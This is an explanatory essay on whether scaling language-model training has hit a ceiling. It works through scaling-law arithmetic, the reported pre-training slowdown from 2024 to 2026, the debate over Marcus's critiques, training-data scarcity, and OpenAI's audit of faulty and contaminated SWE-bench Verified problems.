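# What would show that learning from huge training corpora has hit a ceiling, and why the criteria are disputed

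## What is claimed when learning from large corpora is said to have a ceiling

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from learning to predict a training corpus, a very large collection of text, images and computer code. Developers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means increasing model size, data and computing power together while keeping the method much the same. Critics say this way of learning has a ceiling that more data or computing power will not raise. Defenders reply that the supposed limits have either been overcome or turned out to be faults in the tests.

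Both sides use the word "ceiling" for several different claims. People have cited a slowdown in training, a puzzle that models keep failing and a shortage of electricity as evidence of "the" ceiling, though these have little to do with each other. Telling the claims apart requires some knowledge of how developers build a system, because they build it in stages and a limit may affect only one stage.

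### How a current system is made

Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses most of the corpus. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) can be adjusted. It receives a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, normally L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, and the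 program makes those changes and repeats the process on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for the better ones. Human raters may supply the reward, but in mathematics and programming a checking program can do so. This variant matters a good deal to the dispute because the signal then comes from whether an answer is right rather than from what somebody once wrote.

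After training, a developer can still improve a model's answers with inference compute, the computing power that the finished model uses for each reply. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer point by point. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. A developer can also use a harness, software that gives the model tools, a memory and repeated attempts, so that it can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again.

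For years, most gains came from larger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, yet it beats the older model on a range of benchmarks, so judging progress only by the size of training runs would have suggested a decline. A ceiling on pre-training therefore need not be a ceiling on the whole system, though it might become one if the later stages can only draw out capabilities that pre-training has already produced.

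### Associative learning, from Pavlov's dog to gradient descent

Much of the argument concerns associative learning, which people studied long before there were computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces it to David Hume, who held that ideas became linked when the corresponding perceptions had occurred together, resembled each other or were related as cause and effect. Ivan Pavlov studied it experimentally by pairing a bell with meat powder until the bell alone made his dogs salivate. Edward Thorndike added the effect of consequences. His cats learned to lift a lever because lifting it opened the door of their box, and his Law of Effect of 1911 holds that satisfaction strengthens a response and discomfort weakens it.

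Mere togetherness turned out not to be enough. In work published in 1969 Leon Kamin taught rats that a light announced a shock, then added a sound that always came with the light. The rats learned nothing about the sound, although it accompanied every further shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this "blocking" in 1972 by making surprise the condition of learning. In the usual notation their rule is

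ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where V is the strength of the link between a cue and the outcome, ΣV is the sum of those strengths over all the cues present, λ is the most that the outcome can support, and α and β set the speed. Once the light alone has reached λ, the bracket is zero, and the sound has no error left to learn from.

Training a language model follows the same pattern. Each weight w is updated by the rule w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. For the score that the network computes for any one token, the slope of the loss is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token came next or 0 if it did not. The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes Rescorla's 1988 remark that an early training rule for neural networks was "virtually identical" to the Rescorla-Wagner model. Some dispute calling this kind of learning associative.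 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel think that a theory with error correction has given up the simplicity that made associationism attractive. In the broad sense relevant to the ceiling dispute, associative learning means gradually strengthening or weakening connections in response to experience, without explicit rules to start from.

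Rothschild argues in his unpublished draft that modern AI vindicates a modest associationism. He begins with supervised learning, in which a system sees inputs paired with correct outputs. Researchers have recast very different problems in this form. In language modelling, the correct output is the next token. Image generators learn to predict the noise that a program has added, in a known amount, to pictures. A chess program learns to predict how promising a position is, with later positions in the game supplying the target. One gradual, error-driven learning rule thus works across language, vision and games, much as associationists had hoped. Rothschild thinks this also refutes an old objection, that such networks could not account for structured thinking. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pressed the objection in 1988, and Peter Carruthers still held in 2002 that there were "principled reasons"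 for it.

The vindication is conditional, since Rothschild leaves it to psychology to decide whether AI systems are good models of human learners at all. It is also limited in several ways. The training may be associative, but what a trained model does at inference looks much more like reasoning than like conditioning. The successes also depend on architectures that no associationist envisaged, such as the attention mechanism, which current models use to weigh one part of a text against another. And a shared learning rule does not show that learners start out blank, because human infants may still bring inborn structure to number, agency or space.

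The point about inference bears on a ceiling because, if associative training can produce a system whose workings are no longer associative, the objection that it "has only learned associations" does not establish a limit on what the system can do. But this rebuts only the claim that such training cannot produce more than association. Rothschild grants that general-purpose networks without specially built aids do not recover Newton's laws, even from extensive observations of bodies that obey them.

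### Three senses of "ceiling"

Some decline in returns is part of the plan. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D, commonly in the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with A, B, α and β fitted to past models (these α and β have nothing to do with the rats') and E the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee text completely. On this curve every doubling buys less than the last. A ceiling in the sense of falling returns has to mean more than that, namely that returns fall faster than the formula allows. If so, new and larger base models should land above the curve. A run of models on or below it would refute the claim.

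OpenAI released such a record of its base models late in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, bases the claim in his title on its measurements on held-out code, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, even see an acceleration over the past year or so. Yet in the same month as Raschka's post, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI finds that scaling is hitting limits. These findings can all be true, because loss can keep falling at the expected rate while each step costs more or gives users less of what they want.

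Another claim is that some particular ability is unreachable at any scale, even if loss keeps falling smoothly. If so, scores on fresh tests of that ability should stay flat from one generation of models to the next while other scores climb. A single model that acquires the ability by the same method would refute the claim, which makes it the boldest of the claims and, in principle, the easiest to test. In practice, people disagree about what counts as acquiring the ability and what counts as the same method. When a model passes only after reinforcement learning, or only with a harness that lets it run code, a critic can fairly object that scaling did not produce the ability. A defender can fairly reply that base models are no longer sold without such additions.

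Another claim is that the inputs will run out. Data, money or power may stop growing even though each further unit would have improved the models as much as the curve predicted. Continued growth past the forecast date would count against this claim, as would a way to reach the same result with fewer inputs. The figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are hard to reconcile. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would bring it to roughly 3,000 times today's amount by 2030, but the forecasts of no hard limit in energy, chips or data cover growth of only 125 times, or three years at that pace. Money may run short sooner. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in computing, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* reports a warning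 from Christopher Wood, a strategist at the brokerage Jefferies, that borrowing costs and credit risk could end the investment cycle early, although Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are still forecast to spend more than $1.04 trillion in 2027. If investors did pull out, AI progress might well slow down, but that would not be evidence of a limit on what learning from a corpus can achieve.

### Competence and performance

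A test score measures performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion under given conditions. The claim that some abilities are unreachable is about competence, which is what the system is able to do. Millière (2024) argues in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* that a system can succeed without the competence and fail despite having it.

The philosopher Ned Block described the pure case of success without competence in a 1981 thought experiment. His imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead, converses like an adult because a large team has stored a good reply to everything anyone might say to it. It only looks up answers, and hardly any philosopher would call it intelligent. Millière and Buckner point out that language models can come close to this, because their corpora may contain the test questions with the answers, which is called contamination.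 A model can also succeed without having seen the exact question if the pattern is familiar. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 a classic false-belief task, in which one must predict the behaviour of a person who does not know what the test-taker knows, and found that it performed comparably to nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories without changing the required inference, and the model no longer appeared to understand other minds.

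A model can fail at a task despite having the competence for it, as happened with the addition of large numbers. Models did badly at this and did not improve gradually as they grew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that performance jumped when researchers prompted them to work step by step. A plot of the earlier scores against model size would have been flat, and someone might have called that a ceiling. Part of the difficulty came from how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-3, for example, receives 940 as one token and 941 as two, "9" and "41". One can reasonably object that the prompt supplied some of the missing skill, but schoolchildren get the same prompt. Cameron Buckner calls the habit of granting such help to people and refusing it to machines "comparative bias".

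### The critics' case in 2018, and the positions now

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, gave an early full statement of the critics' case in *Deep Learning* (2018). He wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, "may well be approaching a wall", and listed ten limits. It needs enormous amounts of data, whereas a person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can use the word at once. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. For example, a program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Deep learning has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses, and it struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states. It is opaque, makes poor use of prior knowledge, cannot inherently tell causation from correlation, and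 presumes a stable world. Engineers find it hard to build on, and its answers are not fully trustworthy because it is easy to fool. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to reading-comprehension passages, the average accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

Marcus traced many of these problems to a single cause, which he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, in binary digits, and showed them only even numbers. They returned new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. A weight in such a network changes only when the unit that feeds it is active, and the last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the weights on the connections from that digit never changed. Training on more even numbers would not have changed them, and adding units and layers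 did not help either. Marcus called the region around the training examples the training space, and argued that networks interpolate within it and cannot extrapolate beyond it.

This is a small example of the claim that some competence is unreachable, but it depends on the training data being scarce. A few odd numbers in the training set would have fixed the problem, and Marcus conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique. The dispute has since been largely about how much of what people care about lies inside the space that a corpus of trillions of tokens spans. Marcus also limited most of his claims to the time of writing, with the words "thus far" in nine of his ten headings. One of his arguments has aged badly. He wrote that open-ended language is not a matter of sorting inputs into a limited set of categories, but a language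 model does exactly that, one token at a time, and Rothschild credits the breakthrough to a recasting of this kind. Chatbots can now handle questions that Marcus thought were out of reach, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but his paper has been online for years, so a right answer to that exact question is weak evidence.

Experts disagree about whether progress will plateau or accelerate, and their positions on learning from large corpora fall roughly into three groups. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to the view that scaling suffices, judging by a proposal that Larsen and colleagues report. He suggests that developers agree on limits to perplexity, a measure of pre-training loss, to restrain AI progress. But he counts advances outside pre-training among the measure's weaknesses, so even he does not fully hold that scaling suffices.

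Marcus is among those who think scaling helps but needs additions. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many and combine it with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He returned to the theme in a 2022 essay, and he has since said that events confirmed what he wrote there.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes closest to claiming that the method is a dead end. He said on a podcast in September 2025 that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature", and added that squirrels do not go to school. On this view, a learner should start from the consequences of its own actions, not from a corpus of other people's words. Rothschild answers that animals may generate their own supervision, since the brain seems to predict its next input and use the error to correct itself, and dopamine signals track the gap between expected and actual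 reward much as Sutton's own algorithms do.

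## The reported slowdown in pre-training, 2024 to 2026

Until late 2024, the claim of falling returns rested mostly on argument. That November, two news reports offered evidence from inside the laboratories. The Information, a technology news site, reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as its next flagship after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than its predecessor. Employees who had used or tested it now said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it might be no better at coding. Around the same time, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

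*Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an Obsolete newsletter article that quotes both reports, concludes that returns to larger pre-training runs seemed to be levelling off, but that deep learning as a whole had another way forward in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The evidence was thin. The employees were anonymous and gave no figures. Sutskever had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which had much less money than its rivals, so, as Obsolete points out, he stood to gain if people believed that scale no longer decided which company led. The Information's sources attributed the slowdown to a shortage of high-quality text. They said that when companies filled the gap with synthetic data, meaning text written by AI systems, the new model came out too much like the old ones.

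OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at thirty times GPT-4o's price per input token. Both sides could cite OpenAI's published results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, up from GPT-4o's 53.6%, a large gain for a model that did not reason step by step before answering. On the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the score rose from 9.3% to 36.7%, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3%. The larger pre-training run had improved results, but reinforcement learning had produced a much larger gain in mathematics, in a model priced at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's rate.

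OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 could not settle the dispute over the returns from larger training runs, though people on both sides treated it as a verdict on scaling.

Since then, the laboratories have mostly contradicted Sutskever. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited the improvement in Gemini 3 partly to pre-training and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". In 2026 OpenAI released the record of its base models that Raschka uses to support his claim that pre-training is not plateauing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed restraining AI progress by limiting perplexity, which implies that he still expects a lower pre-training loss to make models more capable. These companies sell the models they are describing,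 so their statements deserve the same caution as Sutskever's.

### What the scaling law predicts

Whether Orion was a disappointment depends on how much better it ought to have been, and the scaling law gives an answer. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted its best-known version in 2022 to more than 400 models. It is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team built to test it:

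L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which the team estimated at 1.69. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.08, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.16, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute. This divides the size term by 10^0.34, about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, about 1.9, which lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81.

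| Weights | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.87 |

The first hundredfold increase raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean, e^−L) from about 14% to about 16%. The second lowers the loss by half as much. In the last row, the developer uses the hundredfold increase only to add weights, because there is no more text. The loss falls only to 1.87, and adding more weights could not bring it below 1.85, which is E plus the unchanged data term.

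Orion fits this pattern. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers stands for roughly ten times more pre-training compute. By that measure, GPT-4 had a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, but GPT-4.5 had only ten times that of GPT-4. In the example, a hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.123. The formula predicts that a further tenfold increase would lower it by 0.036, less than a third as much. These numbers are only an illustration, because the real models started from other points on the curve. But anyone who expected a second improvement as large as the first would have found Orion disappointing even if its loss had exactly matched the law's prediction.

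The constants in the 2022 fit are uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reconstructed the data behind the fit and got different values: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. If a model of the larger size had a measured loss of 1.85, it would be above the original curve, as expected if there were a ceiling, but well below the refitted curve.

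A flattening loss curve is not evidence of a ceiling, because the scaling law predicts that flattening. A single model with a higher loss than the law predicts would not be enough evidence either, because a poor mix of training data or a bug in the code can also raise the loss.

### Who can check

Placing a model on the curve requires knowing its loss, its size and the amount of its training data. Losses are comparable only if every model predicts the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Developers can arrange all this internally, but outsiders mostly cannot. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter counts (the numbers of weights) or dataset sizes of several of their most resource-intensive recent models. According to Lynch's *Inside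 the AI Index* (2026), the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40 points in a year.

Model size can appear to have plateaued because the leading laboratories have stopped reporting parameter counts. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate from hardware and usage, has kept rising.

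OpenAI's record of its base models provides some of the missing evidence. If loss keeps falling from one generation to the next, progress has not stopped, at least on the held-out code that Raschka used. Checking whether loss fell as fast as the formula predicts would also require each model's parameter count (N) and amount of training data (D). Developers have also improved their architectures and cleaned up their data, so a new model could have a lower loss than the old curve predicts even if returns to size alone had weakened.

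In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The data included pre-training metrics, according to a German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Such figures could settle whether returns are falling faster than the scaling law predicts. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it too. METR's finding also concerns AI development as a whole, so it could hold even if pre-training contributed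 little to the speed-up.

### Skills that stop improving

The other possible sign of a ceiling, a skill that stalls while the loss falls, is easier to study from outside, because anyone can test models whose weights are public. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach after post-training with a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models on six benchmarks and tested more than 2,000 further ones themselves. An average would have mixed good post-training with bad, so they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They described this boundary with an S-shaped curve,

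q(z) = y₀ + H·σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

in which z is the base-ten logarithm of the pre-training compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, H is the height of the climb, and a and b set its position and steepness. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little less than twice what Chinchilla used, the boundary lay at 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for GPQA.

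Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period, aiming for 98% of models to fall below it, and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, which cover science questions, professional knowledge and two kinds of general reasoning, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of that target. On these benchmarks, newer post-training methods had hardly raised what a given amount of pre-training compute could achieve. In mathematics, the boundary kept moving up. Consistent with this, base models, which have had no post-training, already came close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic and professional knowledge, but fell well short of it in mathematics and instruction-following.

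If pre-training stopped improving, mathematics scores could keep rising for some time, but scores on knowledge tests probably could not, so a ceiling on pre-training should show first on knowledge tests. GPT-4.5's results also suggest this, since it trailed the small reasoning model most in mathematics and much less on science questions.

Two features of the method limit what it can show about a ceiling. An S-shaped curve flattens at the top by construction, whatever later data would have shown. The six benchmarks also measure only finished answers, without loss figures, so scores could level off because of a fault in the test as easily as a limit in the models. Contamination could instead have hidden a ceiling in mathematics by inflating the newer scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for it among leading models on the 2025 AIME and found no clear evidence.

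### How much text is left

The shortage of text that The Information's sources described would be one kind of ceiling, where the training data runs out. Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers have publicly said that high-quality human text has run out, which they call "peak data". It also cites a more cautious projection from Epoch AI that the supply will run out between 2026 and 2032, under certain assumptions. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Leading models were trained on tens of trillions of tokens by the early 2020s, according to Stanford HAI, and more recent figures are incomplete.

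With the 2022 constants, the data term in the Chinchilla formula is 0.086 at 14 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. Training on all the remaining text would therefore lower the loss by another 0.05, less than half the reduction from the first hundredfold increase in the table. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, which had at most 500 billion tokens. But it suggests that when the text runs out, more of it would help only a little, unless small differences in loss greatly affect what a model can do.

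Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace scarce human text in pre-training. Models can deteriorate badly when synthetic text replaces real text, but apparently not when enough real text stays in the mix. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, but the resulting model is no better than one trained on real data alone. The speed-up saves money without raising the limit on model quality. In post-training, synthetic examples do improve reasoning and the handling of long texts. Human text is also getting harder to find, because by one estimate AI systems have written more than half of new online content since January 2025. Some developers now pay for text that is not openly available, as Amazon does for *New York Times* articles.

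Careful selection may make the existing stock of training text go further. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose makers removed duplicates and poor text from its training data. The model has 32 billion weights, against an estimated 3 trillion for Grok 4, and reached "comparable" results on several benchmarks. That word overstates its performance on the 2025 AIME, where the chapter's own chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4. The result is still impressive for a model about ninety times smaller, and it weakens any forecast that treats every token as equally useful.

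### Rising scores and scarce inputs

Defenders can counter with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness k, chosen so that the logistic function σ(k(C − d)) matches the models' actual scores as closely as possible. The index can therefore compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the pace since 2024 has been about 14 to 15 points a year, clearly faster than before.

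That is good evidence against a general slowdown in AI, but weak evidence about pre-training, because the formula doesn't account for how a model reached its answers. A better base model, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and a better harness all raise C in the same way. The index also began rising faster at about the time reasoning models arrived, as one would expect if Sutskever had been right about pre-training and developers had found something else to scale. Steady growth in the index also doesn't show steady returns on compute. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, as reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each year's 14 points required about five times as much compute as the last. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions even the evidence against a general slowdown. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can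 mark, and that forecasts built on such scores, including those of how long a task a model can complete, greatly overstate what AI does in real research.

Two Stanford publications from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether there is a ceiling. The first finding listed in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, published in April, is that "AI capability is not plateauing" but accelerating. In November, according to Constantin's summary, the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reported that scaling lacked new, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models cost too much.

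The AI Index bases its statement mainly on test scores. Several models matched or exceeded human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with faults of its own, rose from 60% to near 100% in a year. Lynch adds that the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical computer tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3%. These results are evidence against the claim that finished systems cannot acquire such skills, but they don't show which stage of training produced the gains. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter behind the statement, notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks, and Lynch lists tasks on which AI still lagged in the spring of 2026, including telling the time and planning in several steps.

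In the first of its twelve takeaways, reproduced in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the AI100 panel writes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier is therefore shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. This claim is about inputs, and it is milder than Constantin's headline, which has scaling "running out of road". In the last takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects equally large surprises in the next five if it continues. The panel therefore agrees with the AI Index about capability. The AI Index's chapter on research and development also raises the panel's concern about data, so the two differ at most in emphasis.

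The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to take over now, but such forecasts have a poor record. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the panel, gave a talk on the report in November. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the talk would cover why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

### Was Marcus right in 2022?

Gary Marcus published his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, long before Orion and a year before GPT-4, and Altman, Elon Musk and many others mocked it. In early 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had vindicated him. He had written that more data and computing power alone would not lead to human-level general intelligence, that scaling laws were observed regularities with no guarantee of continuing, and that the field would need new techniques, above all the "neurosymbolic"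 mix of neural networks and explicit rules he had advocated in 2018. He said that reasoning models were such a new technique, and that DeepSeek's R1 even used a "rule-based reward system". He counted AlphaFold, the protein-folding program whose creators won a Nobel Prize, as another success for the neurosymbolic approach.

He has a strong case that new techniques are needed. A larger base model that matched the reasoning models in mathematics would have refuted him, but GPT-4.5, the closest to such a test, scored less than half of what o3-mini did. Still, new techniques can be useful even if pre-training has not hit a wall. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, estimates that reasoning improves scores on certain mathematics and science tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If that is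 right, pre-training alone could also have reached those scores, and the obstacle was the expense of ten times as much compute.

R1 is weaker evidence for neurosymbolic AI than Marcus suggests. The rules belonged to the program that checked its answers during reinforcement learning. The finished model runs without that program and is a neural network that predicts one token after another. Defenders can add that this training was still associative learning in the broad sense. In a preliminary version of R1, DeepSeek applied only this kind of reinforcement learning to a base model, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. As Marcus would expect, the base model had not acquired this ability in usable form from its corpus, but it did not need a symbolic component to acquire it, which supports the defenders.

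A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is closer to what Marcus had in mind, because the program manipulates symbols by explicit rules while the system is answering. Whether this counts as a success for learning from a corpus depends on the question. The tool counts as part of the system if the question is what AI systems will be able to do, but finding out what the network has learned requires testing it again without the tool. Even then, the network keeps the skill of choosing the right program to write, which it learned largely from a corpus full of code.

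Marcus also claimed that reasoning models improve only in certain domains, such as coding and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. The findings of Zhang and colleagues partly support him, since the boundaries they found moved in mathematics but hardly at all on four other benchmarks. Later developments have weakened other parts of his case. He noted in early 2025 that there was still no GPT-5 and that the field had seen only one more giant leap since his essay. GPT-5 appeared about six months later, and the Epoch index has risen by another 17 points since. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work, though he cited its invented figures as proof that the old weaknesses remained.

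His essay was right that developers would add other methods to scaling. Its title claimed more, but the evidence for an actual wall is much weaker. If all further gains now came from those other methods, a larger base model would no longer help once a developer had applied them. But among the open models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the best scores after post-training still rose with pre-training compute.

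## A coding benchmark whose scores stopped rising: SWE-bench Verified

Most evidence about what finished models can do comes from benchmarks, and benchmark scores can stop rising for reasons mostly unrelated to the models. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Its scores climbed steeply through 2025 and then levelled off at about 81%. OpenAI, which assembled the test, examined the problems that one of its models kept failing and found that most were faulty.

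### What a model has to do

The problems come from GitHub, a website where users of open-source software report faults ("issues") and programmers submit fixes. A model receives the text of one issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It does not see the tests that grade its work. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

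The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and took its problems from 12 Python projects. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models from before 2025 scored between 16.8% and 49.0%. The best score had reached 74.9% by August 2025, but it rose only to 80.9% in the next six months. The top five models in the comparison scored within 1.3 points of one another, although their scores on GPQA, a test of science questions, differed by as much as 9.1 points.

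### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 reasoning model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They concluded that 59.4% of the problems (about 82) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

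In 35.5% of the audited problems, only one way of writing the repair passes the tests. For example, one issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The programmer who fixed it wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import the function by that name. The name isn't in the issue, so a working repair that uses a different one fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests cover work that the model wasn't told to do. For example, one change to a mathematics library fixed three issues, but the model is given only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

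The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, and faulty problems are bound to be more common in that group. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. That page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all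 three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the probe shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how many.

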